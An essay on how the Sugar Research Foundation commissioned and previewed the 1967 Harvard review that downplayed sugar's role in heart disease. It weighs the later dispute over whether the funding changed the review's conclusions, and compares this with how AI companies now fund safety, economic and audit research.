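# The sugar industry's funding of a 1967 heart-disease review as a warning about AI companies that fund safety research

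## What the sugar industry's own documents show

In 1967 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a two-part review by three Harvard nutritionists, who blamed heart disease on fat and cholesterol and played down sugar. A sugar trade body had commissioned the review, paid for it and received drafts, but the public learned of this only in 2016. In *Food Industry Funding of Nutrition Research* (2016), Marion Nestle, a nutrition scholar at New York University, hoped the episode would warn anyone who handles food-company research. Critics have since applied the same warning to AI companies, because those companies pay for much of the research into whether their own systems are safe.

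### The dispute over diet and heart disease

In coronary heart disease (CHD), fatty deposits narrow the arteries that supply the heart, and a clot that closes one of them causes a heart attack. Tate, Namkung and Noymer (2016) calculated in *Did the 1918 influenza cause the twentieth century cardiovascular mortality epidemic* that by 1958 the age-adjusted American death rate from cardiovascular causes was about 1.8 times the rate from all other causes combined. Deaths from CHD did not peak until the late 1960s, according to *Challenges of Ascertaining National Trends in the Incidence of Coronary Heart Disease*. Men died of it in disproportionate numbers, and many researchers suspected that their diet was a cause.

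Two physiologists became identified with the two main suspected causes of heart disease. Ancel Keys, an American, blamed fat, especially the saturated fat in meat and dairy foods, which raises blood cholesterol. John Yudkin, in Britain, blamed sugar. In 1957 Yudkin reported that a country's coronary deaths tracked its sugar consumption more closely than its fat consumption. *John Yudkin's hypothesis* contrasts this finding with Keys's view. Comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effects of sugar and fat, because people in rich countries tend to eat more of both, and rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways. *Fat, Sugar, Whole Grains and Heart Disease*, a later survey of the dispute, calls the evidence for Yudkin's case weak.

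The Sugar Research Foundation (SRF) had an obvious interest in who won. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) reports that the American sugar industry founded the SRF in New York in 1943, and in 1949 created the Sugar Association to oversee it alongside a separate public relations arm. The SRF's job was to fund research, much of it in universities. It funded both Keys and Fredrick Stare, the head of Harvard's nutrition department. Both men received their first sugar-industry grants in 1944, according to Neurath (2025) in *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*. Neurath is arguing against water fluoridation in that paper, so his reading of the industry's motives needs some caution.

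### The letters

In 2007 Cristin Kearns, then a practising dentist, heard a conference speaker say that no evidence linked sugar to chronic disease. Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research* describes how she quit her job to look for the industry's papers. In 2010 a web search led her to the files of Roger Adams, an organic chemist who sat on the scientific advisory board of the Sugar Research Foundation (SRF) from 1959 until his death in 1971. The files are held at the University of Illinois and include 319 documents about the SRF, totalling 1,551 pages. A year later she spent several days in Harvard's medical library going through boxes of letters left by Mark Hegsted, who co-wrote the 1967 review. She found only 27 documents there, totalling 31 pages, but they include Hegsted's correspondence with the SRF, which sponsored the review.

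Kearns and two colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, Schmidt and Glantz, arranged the material by date. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research*, which they published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2016, is the source of most of what is known about the commission.

In 1954 the SRF's president, Henry Hass, gave a speech to a meeting of sugar beet technologists, who published it in their proceedings as *What's New in Sugar Research?* Hass told them that leading nutritionists were tracing heart disease to the fat in the American diet. Fat supplied 40 percent of the country's calories, twice what he considered normal. If carbohydrates regained the difference and sugar kept its share of the carbohydrate market, Americans would eat over a third more sugar per head. His arithmetic is correct, since carbohydrates would rise from 48.5 to 68.5 percent of calories, an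 increase of about 41 percent, and sugar would rise in proportion. Hass also promised "a tremendous improvement in general health", and nothing in the speech suggests that he doubted it.

Hass was equally frank about how the SRF chose its projects. It asked of every proposal, "If successful, what value will it have for the sugar industry?" Hass had declined to fund the first chemical synthesis of sucrose (ordinary table sugar) because he thought it commercially useless, though he admired the achievement. Work connected with Stare's laboratory at Harvard did pass the test. Rats there had ended up at the same weight whether their water contained sugar or an artificial sweetener, and the SRF was "betting a considerable amount of money" that repeating the experiment with obese people would show that sweeteners don't help people lose weight. Stare guessed that it would. The foundation's dealings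 with his department therefore began at least a decade before the review.

In December 1964 John Hickson, the SRF's vice president and director of research, warned in an internal memo that several laboratories were reporting sugar to be a worse source of calories than other carbohydrates, and he named Yudkin. He proposed that the SRF "embark on a major program". The SRF would poll the public, hold a symposium where critics would have to face their peers, and pay for studies to find weak points in the experiments unfavorable to sugar and repeat them with corrections. It could then publish the data and "refute our detractors".

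The following June, the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a group of papers that made matters worse for the sugar industry. One found that sucrose raised triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, more than starch did, and an editorial in the same issue cited the findings as support for Yudkin. On 11 July 1965, the *New York Herald Tribune* devoted a full page to the research. Two days later, the SRF's executive committee approved Project 226, a review of the literature on carbohydrates and cholesterol metabolism. Hegsted and Robert McGandy would write it under the supervision of Stare, who had recently joined the SRF's scientific advisory board as an ad hoc member.

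The SRF first offered $1,500, with $500 for Hegsted and $1,000 for McGandy, to be paid half at the start and half when a journal accepted the article. It eventually paid $6,500, about $48,900 in 2016 dollars. This was a small sum for the industry. In his 1954 speech, Hass had announced that the Sugar Association would spend $600,000 a year for at least three years on telling the public about sugar, so the review cost roughly one percent of one year of that campaign. The payment terms gave the authors a reason to get the review published but did not formally tie the fee to any particular conclusion.

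Hickson made his wishes known in other ways. The SRF described the commission as a review of the papers that find "some special metabolic peril in sucrose", a phrase that hints at its opinion of them. Hegsted asked Hickson to supply the articles, and Hickson sent at least five that threatened the industry. Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz infer that he wanted the authors to criticise them. In a letter explaining the SRF's interest in the claims against sucrose, Hickson wrote that he would "be disappointed if this aspect is drowned out" by a more general survey. Hegsted replied that the authors were "well aware of your particular interest in carbohydrate" and would cover it as well as they could.

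Another letter from 1965 shows that Hickson, the SRF's research director, privately took seriously the idea that sugar might behave differently from starch. This complicates the view that the sponsor simply wanted bad news buried. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) describes the letter. Earlier trials by other researchers had found that diets high in sucrose and diets high in starch affected blood cholesterol differently, but Hegsted and his colleagues had found no difference in their own trial. Hickson asked Hegsted whether thiamine, a vitamin that gut bacteria make in varying amounts depending on the carbohydrate they receive, might explain the disagreement. He wrote that the possibility had "disturbed me for some time" and that he was not convinced anyone had ruled it out. He was, however, writing to a scientist whose latest result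 already suited the industry.

In April 1966 Hegsted told the SRF that the review was late because a group of researchers in Iowa kept producing new evidence that linked sugar to CHD. With each paper, he wrote, "we have to rework a section in rebuttal". That phrase has damaged his reputation, though it can be read as the complaint of a man who thought the Iowa work was wrong and had to keep explaining why. But he was writing to the sponsor about papers the sponsor disliked, and he assumed that a new finding against sugar called for a reply.

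That September Hickson asked whether he would get "another copy of the draft", which suggests that he had already seen one. Hegsted expected to send it within a week or two. Hickson received the final version a few days before Hegsted planned to submit it to the journal, and wrote that "this is quite what we had in mind". The first part of the review, *Dietary fats, carbohydrates and atherosclerotic vascular disease* (McGandy, Hegsted and Stare, 1967), appeared on 27 July 1967.

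### One standard for sugar, another for fat

The letters show what the SRF hoped to get. Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz also examined the published review to see whether McGandy, Hegsted and Stare had treated evidence against sugar and evidence against fat the same way. They concluded that the reviewers criticised the sugar studies harshly but passed over similar weaknesses in the fat studies. Kearns said in Pacific Standard's *The Scientific Paper a Sugar Industry Group Commissioned for $50,000* that the fat studies got "a free pass".

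The review included a comparison of 14 countries, which Nestle reprinted beside her commentary. Deaths rise with the amount of sugar in a country's food supply, and they rise in much the same way with saturated fat, so the comparison gave no basis for blaming one and clearing the other. Yet McGandy and his co-authors set aside the population studies that implicated sugar, arguing that too many other factors could explain the pattern, and then used studies of the same design as evidence against fat. Their objection was sound, but it applied equally to the studies of fat.

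The review's discussion of mechanisms depended on which substance in the blood researchers should watch. Saturated fat raises cholesterol, while the new findings about sugar mostly concerned triglycerides. The suspected cause was fructose, which makes up half of the sucrose molecule and is absent from starch. At the time, many researchers thought that high levels of either cholesterol or triglycerides might lead to CHD, but the reviewers held that only cholesterol mattered. UCSF's *Sugar Papers Reveal Industry Role in Shifting National Heart Disease Focus* (2016) explains that this choice made the amount of sugar in the American diet look less dangerous than it would have if triglycerides had also been considered. This may have been the review's most consequential choice, and it is also the hardest for an ordinary reader to notice, because a decision about what to measure looks like a technicality.

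Animal experiments received a fair description and then a dismissal. McGandy and his co-authors reported that rats on starch had lower blood cholesterol than rats on sucrose and excreted more bile acid, which is one way the body gets rid of cholesterol. They reported, too, that an antibiotic raised cholesterol in the starch group and left the sucrose group unchanged, a hint that gut bacteria were involved. They nevertheless concluded that such experiments had little value for judging sugar's risk to people, who rarely eat diets so low in fat and so high in sugar. The case against fat did not have to clear this hurdle, since the authors rested it on human trials. (The SRF evidently saw more use in rats than its reviewers did: it chose them for a sugar study of its own soon afterwards.)

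The reviewers treated the evidence on sugar and fat most differently when they discussed trials in people. In one experiment, volunteers who ate less sugar and more vegetables improved, but the reviewers discounted the result because they considered such a large change in diet impractical. They gave few details of how researchers had run the fat trials and no figures for the size of the effect. Yet they declared that there was "no doubt" that the only dietary changes Americans needed to make to prevent CHD were to eat less cholesterol and replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat, the type found in most vegetable oils.

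Together, these judgements ruled out nearly every type of study that had found evidence against sugar. The authors treated only trials that measured blood cholesterol as decisive, and by that measure fat looked most harmful.

Walter Willett, who had known Hegsted and later ran Harvard's nutrition department, told Scientific American that the evidence against fat was "considerably stronger" in the 1960s than the evidence against sugar, and that he would agree with most of the review's interpretations. If he is right, some of the review's unequal treatment of fat and sugar reflects unequal evidence. That would not explain why the review criticised a flaw in some studies but did not mention the same flaw in others. Kearns and her co-authors read the review critically, but they did not ask independent raters, unaware of the funding, to score how it handled each study. Readers can check the examples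 they cite, but they chose those examples knowing who had funded the review.

The SRF had good reason to want a review rather than a single experiment, because a review in a leading journal summarizes the evidence for doctors and officials, few of whom will go back to the original studies. The industry later cited the 1967 review in pamphlets for policymakers. Kearns thought its method of sorting the evidence resembled that of the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, and she suspected that the industry wanted to preempt officials who might define how to assess the risks of sugar.

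### Disclosure, and the limits of the archive

The 1967 review listed the Nutrition Foundation, which food companies funded, among the supporters of its authors' research. It did not mention the SRF, which had paid for the article itself. A partial list can mislead readers more than no disclosure would, because readers who see some industry money declared tend to assume the list is complete.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* did not require authors to disclose conflicts of interest, meaning financial or other ties that could bias their judgement, until 1984, so Stare and his colleagues broke no journal rule. By 2016 it asked authors to disclose all financial conflicts from the 36 months before publication and barred those with major research support from relevant companies from writing reviews. Stanton Glantz, one of Kearns's co-authors, wanted the journal to attach a note to the 1967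 article explaining its origins, but the journal told Scientific American that it planned no action. The Sugar Association conceded that the SRF "should have exercised greater transparency" but maintained that sugar has no unique role in heart disease.

Nestle called the documents a "smoking gun", and it is hard to disagree with her about the sponsor's intentions. It is less clear how much the sponsor influenced the text. Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz found no direct evidence that the SRF wrote or changed any of it. Hickson received drafts, but no letter records a comment or an edit from him, and the case that he shaped the conclusions is circumstantial. The files also cover only one trade body and come from the papers of one adviser and one author. They may not be typical of what the SRF wrote internally, and the study did not examine other food industries or the other scientists and organisations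 campaigning against saturated fat in the same years. McGandy, Hegsted, Stare and Hickson had all died before anyone could question them. Nestle allows that the review's authors may have obliged their funder deliberately, done so without noticing, or sincerely believed that fat was the greater threat.

The 2016 paper had a disclosure problem of its own, though a far smaller one. *JAMA Internal Medicine* corrected it after publication to add information about its funding. Its acknowledgements also list support for travel to the archives from Gary Taubes, a journalist and prominent critic of sugar who published *The Case Against Sugar* that same year.

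## Whether the money changed the conclusions

The SRF wanted a review that defended sugar, and it got one. That does not show whether the payment changed the conclusions of McGandy, Hegsted and Stare, who might have reached the same ones without it.

### The historians' objection

Johns and Oppenheimer, two historians of public health, see no good evidence that the money mattered much. In *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018), they argued that the sugar industry's critics had "overextended the analogy" with tobacco and judged scientists of the 1960s by later standards.

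Their argument rests mainly on the order of events described in CUNY SPH's press release *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018). By the mid-1960s, Hegsted's group had completed a study in which saturated fat from foods such as butter raised cholesterol, while sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had paid for the study and was dismayed by the result. The SRF later learned of the findings and paid the same scientists to review the literature and elaborate on their theory. If this is right, the scientists already held their view when the SRF hired them.

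Hegsted's later career fits that picture. Willett told Scientific American that Hegsted lost a job at the US Department of Agriculture for standing up to the beef industry. Willett also said he very much doubted that Hegsted would alter a conclusion for money, though Willett is not a neutral witness, since he holds a professorship named after Stare. A finding against butter was hardly what dairy companies had paid for, although the 2016 Slate Star Codex blog post *Some Context For That NYT Sugar Article* notes that they put up with low-fat advice for a while because it let them sell low-fat milk.

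Johns and Oppenheimer add that the Harvard view was mainstream. The American Heart Association had already told all Americans to limit saturated fat, while few experts supported the sugar theory. Nearly everyone in nutrition took food-industry money, including scientists who blamed sugar, and the National Dairy Council had funded key studies behind the case against fat. In *Science AMA Series* (2023), the archived text of a public question session from 2018, Johns said that he had never taken money from the sugar industry and that the *Science* article had no outside funding. A sugar-industry representative did email the two historians after publication to ask how they had become interested in the subject.

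All this makes it likely that Hegsted would have blamed fat whoever was paying, but he might not have written the same article. Without the SRF's commission, there might have been no review in 1967, or one that spent far fewer pages on sugar.

### The exchange of letters

The UCSF researchers Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and Glantz replied in *Science* that May with *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018). They objected that the historians had attacked news stories, press releases and a podcast instead of the team's peer-reviewed papers. They stood by their finding that the 1967 review used a double standard. They wrote that Hegsted's earlier beliefs and his record with other sponsors had "no bearing" on this finding, because scientists have always had a duty to apply objective criteria.

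A review can be slanted even when its authors are sincere. But the slant alone does not show what caused it, a point Johns and Oppenheimer pressed in their rejoinder. Reviews in the mid-1960s typically mixed published findings with expert opinion and tended to reflect what their authors already thought. Largely for that reason, reformers later promoted systematic reviews, which follow explicit rules for finding and selecting studies. The historians added that Kearns and her colleagues had presented no evidence that the review would have come out differently without sugar money.

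The two sides also disagreed about what the UCSF group had claimed. In their letter, Kearns and colleagues denied ever concluding that the review "meaningfully shaped the course of dietary science and policy". They had said only that the evidence suggested the industry might have a long history of influence. They had made much stronger claims to journalists. Glantz told *Scientific American* that the review had delayed a scientific consensus on sugar and heart disease "for decades". The historians quoted similar remarks made to the *New York Times* and National Public Radio, and wrote that authors are responsible for their own words wherever they appear.

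The abstract of *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research*, and not only the interviews, suggests that the industry's research programme "successfully cast doubt" on the dangers of sucrose, which is a claim about effects as well as intentions. Other writers have since repeated the stronger claim. *John Yudkin's hypothesis*, for example, says that the SRF's efforts helped shape the American Heart Association's dietary recommendations. But the association had adopted its position on saturated fat before the review existed, so the review could at most have reinforced it.

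Norman Temple points out in *Fat, Sugar, Whole Grains and Heart Disease* that nobody had established how sugar might cause CHD, and that studies following large groups of people over time had found no clear link. He considers the industry's payments "probably a minor" reason for the sugar theory's failure. That seems a better estimate than Glantz's claim that decades were lost, which depends on a guess about how the debate would have gone without the payments.

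### Paying people who already agree

The facts each side cites are compatible if the SRF practised selective funding, paying researchers who already held a view that suited it. Nobody would have had to change their mind. The SRF knew what Hegsted's study had found and Stare sat on its advisory board, so it had little need to edit drafts.

Selective funding can mislead readers even if it changes no one's opinion. Suppose ten equally honest researchers each write one review, and five conclude that sugar is harmless while five conclude that it is harmful. A sponsor then pays the first five to write a second review each. Ten of the fifteen reviews now favour sugar, so a doctor who counts papers will see a two-to-one majority even though the experts are evenly split. The money may also help place the new reviews in a better journal.

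This doesn't rule out ordinary bias as well. Willett had confidence in Hegsted but acknowledged that regular contact with the SRF could "induce some subtle bias, even if unconscious". He thought the danger was greater in reviews, because reviewers have to interpret other people's data.

The SRF's 1944 grants to Keys and Stare also complicate the historians' chronology. If Neurath has the date right, sugar money reached Stare's department about two decades before the dairy-funded study, and the SRF cannot have picked either man for his side in a dispute that Yudkin's 1957 paper later helped to start. But it could decide whom to keep funding once it knew their views. Neurath, citing a 1973 exposé by Harvard medical students, also reports that Kellogg and Nabisco, which made sugary cereals, paid Stare annual retainers for more than 15 years, and that these came to a quarter of his salary. Stare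 may have believed everything he wrote, but by the 1960s even he would have found it hard to say what he would have believed without the money.

### Experiments the SRF did not finish, and questions it steered

The SRF's handling of its own experiments looks worse than its handling of the review. In June 1968 it began to pay W.F.R. Pover, at the University of Birmingham in England, to study whether gut bacteria explain why sugar and starch affect blood fats differently. The study, Project 259, used rats raised in isolators to keep them free of bacteria, and Pover received $29,304 over 27 months. In July 1968 the SRF reorganised as the International Sugar Research Foundation and continued the project.

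In August 1970 Pover reported that triglycerides had fallen sharply in germ-free rats on a high-sugar diet. He wanted to expose the same rats to bacteria and keep feeding them sugar. If their triglycerides rose, he would have shown that bacteria were helping to turn sugar into blood fat. He needed about 18 weeks, but his funding ran out in September, about 12 weeks too early. Hickson, who was rating the foundation's projects for sugar executives, rated this one's value as "nil". The foundation did not extend the grant, and Kearns and colleagues found no published results.

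An earlier result was potentially more awkward for the sugar industry. Researchers had associated an enzyme called beta-glucuronidase with bladder cancer, and rats on sugar had less of a substance in their urine that blocks it than rats on ordinary feed did. Under a 1958 US law, a food that caused cancer in animals could lose its status as generally recognised as safe. In October 1969 regulators withdrew that status from cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that had taken customers from sugar, because rats on high doses had developed bladder tumours.

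In a section heading, Kearns and her co-authors write that Project 259 "links sucrose consumption to cancer". A difference in a urinary enzyme inhibitor doesn't support so strong a claim, and the report records no tumours. Pover also had not yet fed his germ-free rats the starch diet, so the most important comparison was missing. Kearns and her co-authors concede that they don't know why the results were never published. Pover may have failed to find other funding, or the finished work may have been unpublishable. Even so, the foundation stopped funding the project within weeks of hearing that an answer was close, and its 1974 summary shows that it understood what the answer was likely to be.

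With tooth decay, unlike heart disease, the industry could not plausibly deny that sugar was a cause. As early as 1950, the SRF stated in its annual report that its dental research aimed to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". When the US National Institute of Dental Research began to plan a National Caries Program to eradicate tooth decay, the foundation convened its own panel, which included eight of the nine members of the institute's steering committee. The foundation then sent the institute a report on research priorities.

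Kearns and colleagues compared that report line by line with the institute's 1971 call for research proposals and found that 78 percent of the report appeared in the call, either word for word or in paraphrase. The programme concentrated on fluoride, food additives and making mouth bacteria less harmful, and it left out ways of getting people to eat less sugar. Some of the overlap may reflect the opinions of scientists who served on both bodies. Even so, the industry could benefit without anyone falsifying a finding, because researchers spent the decade on other questions.

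### What researchers now think about sugar and fat

Later research has not fully supported either side. Temple surveyed the evidence in 2018 and found that people who ate the most saturated fat had about a 6 percent higher risk of CHD than people who ate the least, a difference that could be due to chance. Each additional daily serving of a sugary drink was associated with a 22 percent higher risk of heart attack. Replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat, as the 1967 review advised, probably does some good, though researchers dispute the trials. Replacing it with refined starch or sugar does not. Most of these figures come from observational studies, so other factors may explain them, and Temple had argued for the carbohydrate theory years earlier. The 1967 review was too sure that only fat and cholesterol mattered, but honest scientists also make that kind of mistake.

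### Comparing many studies at once

Historians cannot learn from any archive what the Harvard authors would have written without the SRF's funding. Researchers who suspect a funding effect, the tendency of sponsored studies to favor their sponsors, therefore compare many papers on the same question, using those without industry ties as a control group.

Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, compared systematic reviews of sugary drinks and weight gain by whether they had ties to food companies. The 17 reviews gave 18 conclusions, because one reached different conclusions for adults and children. Two researchers classified the conclusions without knowing about the reviews' financial conflicts of interest, which a third researcher recorded. Of the 6 conclusions from reviews with ties to food companies, 5 were that there was too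 little evidence that the drinks cause weight gain, compared with 2 of the other 12.

Five of the six reviews with conflicts of interest (83.3 percent) reached the conclusion that suited the industry, compared with two of the twelve without (16.7 percent), which gives the published ratio of five. The same counts give a more dramatic-sounding odds ratio of 25, because the odds were 5 to 1 for reviews with conflicts and 2 to 10 for those without. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few reviews, and the 95 percent confidence interval around the fivefold ratio runs from 1.29 to 19.34.

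Forshee was lead author on two of the five industry-friendly reviews, so those two are not independent evidence. The Institute for Public Health and Water Research backed the one review with a conflict of interest that did find a link. If the institute preferred people to drink water, as its name suggests, that review also fits the pattern of conclusions that suit the funder.

Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007), in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, examined 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk from 1999 to 2003. One person classified the sponsors, and others judged the conclusions. Only 111 articles declared any funding. Excluding neutral articles, the odds of a favourable conclusion were 7.61 times as high when industry provided all the funding as when it provided none, with a confidence interval from 1.27 to 45.73.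 This is an odds ratio, so it is not directly comparable with the fivefold figure for reviews.

The experiments in that sample showed the starkest difference by funding source. In *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, a commentary on the study, Katan (2007) reports that none of the 16 experiments funded only by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 7 of the other 19.

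If funding affects conclusions, reviews sponsored by companies with opposite interests should reach opposite conclusions. Daniele Mandrioli, Cristin Kearns and Lisa Bero examined 31 reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* (2016). All four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies reached favourable conclusions, and all four sponsored by competing industries reached unfavourable ones. Conclusions also varied with authors' own financial conflicts of interest. Of the 22 reviews by authors with such a conflict, 18 were favourable, compared with 1 of the 9 others. The paper originally printed that last figure as 4 of 9, which Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero amended in *Correction* (2020). The corrected figure matches the published ratio of 7.36 between the two proportions, while 4 of 9 would give a ratio below 2.

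Slate Star Codex describes the 1967 review as one volley in a long war between "Big Fat" and "Big Sugar". Rival sponsors like these balance the research only if they spend similar sums on the same questions, and nothing ensures that they will.

The effect also appears in pharmaceutical research. Lesser and colleagues cite an analysis by Bekelman and colleagues that pooled 37 studies and found 3.6 times higher odds of a pro-industry conclusion under industry sponsorship. Laura Schmidt gave far larger estimates at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). She said that in two analyses, industry-sponsored studies were 32.7 and 57.3 times more likely to find no added diabetes risk from sugary drinks. If those are ratios of proportions, at most about 3 percent and 2 percent of the comparison studies can have reached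 that conclusion, so a few papers could change the ratios greatly.

### What the ratios cannot separate

A ratio of this kind does not show how funding influenced the published findings, because several mechanisms could produce it, alone or together. Lesser and colleagues suggest that sponsors may fund only studies whose results they expect to like, that researchers may design or analyse studies to suit the sponsor or review the literature selectively, and that either party may delay or withhold unfavourable results.

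We also can't tell from the counts which group is correct. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues admit that independent researchers may have their own biases, and they rely on later trials to argue that sugary drinks cause weight gain. Lesser and his co-authors argue that personal biases tend to cancel out across a field, since one scientist can build a career on a theory and another on refuting it, while funding keeps biasing results in the same direction. That is plausible for a large field with many rival schools, but less so where most experts already agree, as they did about saturated fat in the 1960s.

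Reading each paper more closely may not help much. Mandrioli and her colleagues found a similarly high risk of bias in most of the sweetener reviews. Adam Dunn, a health-data researcher at the University of Sydney, told the National Academies workshop that standard quality checks often score sponsored and independent studies alike even though their conclusions differ. Such checks also cannot detect unpublished studies, as Martin McKee, a professor of public health in London, showed with the example of a German institute that Philip Morris secretly controlled. Between 1981 and 1989, the institute ran more than 800 studies on sidestream smoke, which comes off the burning end of a cigarette. More than 100 animal studies were never published, many of which found this smoke more toxic than what smokers inhale. A comparison of published papers would omit them, as it would omit Project 259.

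Which safeguards work depends on how funding affects conclusions. Keeping sponsors away from drafts and data protects researchers from pressure, but it does not prevent selective funding. Four of the six conflicted reviews of sugary drinks had direct industry funding, and three of those four included a statement that the company had no part in choosing studies or interpreting results. At least two of the three still reached the conclusion the industry would have wanted.

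## What AI companies pay for in safety research, universities and policy work

Kearns had to search two university archives to learn who chose the topic of the 1967 review, who read the drafts and how much the authors were paid. AI companies publish some of this information themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic announce their grant programmes and usually list the questions they want answered. They are less consistent about disclosing who picks the recipients and whether the company reads the work before publication.

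### Grants for safety research

OpenAI has least control over the money it gives for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI commits $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, to the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, created and runs the fund. It holds more than £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and their subjects range from cryptography to cognitive science.

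OpenAI says that its money does not influence how the institute selects projects. The grant lets the institute fund more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed, so applicants in that round are unlikely to have written them to please OpenAI in particular. This is close to arm's-length funding, in which an independent body allocates a company's money and the company has no say over topics, recipients or results.

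The separation isn't complete. BABL AI's *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK-Led Global Coalition to Advance AI Safety Research* lists Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, among the fund's expert advisers, though he may have had no part in choosing grants. It is also unclear how long the arrangement will last. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* website, applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

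OpenAI keeps much more control over its grants for research on AI and mental health, which it launched in December 2025. It offered up to $2 million in total, in awards of $5,000 to $100,000. Adjusted for inflation, the fee for the 1967 review would fall near the middle of that range. OpenAI (2025) told applicants that a panel of its own researchers and experts would choose the winners, and that the money would come from the business, OpenAI Group PBC, not the OpenAI Foundation.

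OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) asks for results that can "inform OpenAI's safety work" as well as help the wider field. Applicants could propose any topic, but OpenAI suggested nine. Most concern how a chatbot should recognise or answer someone in distress, for example whether its safeguards still work when a user writes in slang. None is directly about whether heavy chatbot use causes or worsens mental illness. The call has no rules on who may see drafts or when recipients may publish.

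OpenAI received more than 1,000 entries. If every winner got the maximum, the programme would fund 20 projects, or about one entry in 50. *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (Matias and Epps, 2025) puts the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 at $642,918, more than six times OpenAI's largest award.

### Money for universities and economists

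OpenAI's biggest academic programme is mostly about using AI. In *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025), OpenAI promises $50 million to 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT, Oxford, the California State University system and the Boston Public Library. Split equally, that would be about $3.3 million each, some of it in computing funds and access to OpenAI's models. The planned projects include diagnosing rare diseases, transcribing old books and teaching students to use AI. One project, at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital, is partly about alignment, here meaning making AI's medical decisions fit human values. OpenAI did not announce how much of the $50 million was cash, who would choose the projects or whether it would see results before publication.

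Such a programme can affect safety research even if it funds none. A university that depends on a company for computing power could lose it if its researchers embarrass the company. The announcement contains no evidence that OpenAI has ever used this leverage.

OpenAI is more explicit about its dealings with economists. In June 2026, it invited proposals for an Economic Research Exchange, which pays lead researchers $25,000 per project and adds $7,500 a month for an assistant (OpenAI, 2026). A year-long project with an assistant would bring in $115,000. Successful applicants also get data on how people use OpenAI's products, under a non-disclosure agreement. For many economists, the data will be worth more than the money because they can't get it any other way.

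In return, the research teams must share interim findings with OpenAI's economists and coordinate publication "through the agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI promises that the teams can design and analyse their studies independently. It says it reviews papers for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are fairly clear, but a company and a researcher could easily disagree about the last. The call leaves open whether OpenAI could delay or block a paper, which will depend on the contract each team signs. OpenAI's review rule is public, whereas readers of the 1967 review had no way to know that its sponsor had seen drafts.

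### Anthropic's fund and economic policy

Anthropic has promised much larger sums for policy research. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, reported that the company announced its $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund on 10 June, along with proposals for how the US government should respond if AI raises unemployment. A $150 million fellowship programme for people early in their careers brings the total to $350 million, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

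Anthropic published its priorities six weeks later in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). It wants studies of how firms introduce AI, how workers change jobs, how governments support people who lose their income, how workers might own part of AI's gains, and which public investments do the most good. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund could pay for about 7 to 40 projects. Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply, but individuals can't apply on their own behalf.

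This is a big change from Anthropic's earlier programme, in which it offered researchers $10,000 to $50,000 and asked them to share their findings within six months. The new minimum is $1 million. Anthropic explained that it had found many small grants hard to manage. Larger grants can pay for big randomised trials, which small ones can't, but they leave a handful of institutions heavily dependent on one company's decision.

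Anthropic wrote the policy proposals and is now paying people to test them, so it has a stake in the results. But the answers to some of its questions could cost it money. For instance, it invites studies of who would really bear the cost of taxes on AI profits or computing power. A study of how best to tax sugar would probably have failed the SRF's test of commercial value. Anthropic also welcomes proposals outside its priorities and wants recipients to publish what they learn as they go. In the agenda, it does not specify who will choose the recipients or whether its staff will read drafts.

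Companies also recruit people with influence over policy. Anthropic has announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar will become its first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar is one of three authors named on a March 2025 draft report for California on how to govern the most advanced AI models. Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and shared the 2022 Nobel prize in economics, has joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company describes as an independent body that works to hold it to its mission. Bernanke is a trustee, not an employee, and his formal role is to oversee the company.

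### Testing and auditing the companies' models

Some outside groups assess the companies' own products, which makes their independence especially important. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot programme in which four organisations would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. Three of them, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, specialise in testing AI models, and the fourth, Goodfire, studies how models work internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. These are the right subjects for such rules, which the Harvard reviewers did not have.

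Access matters as much as money, because assessors can only report on what the company lets them see. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

The White House said in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. The commitment is voluntary, and each company will hire its own auditor.

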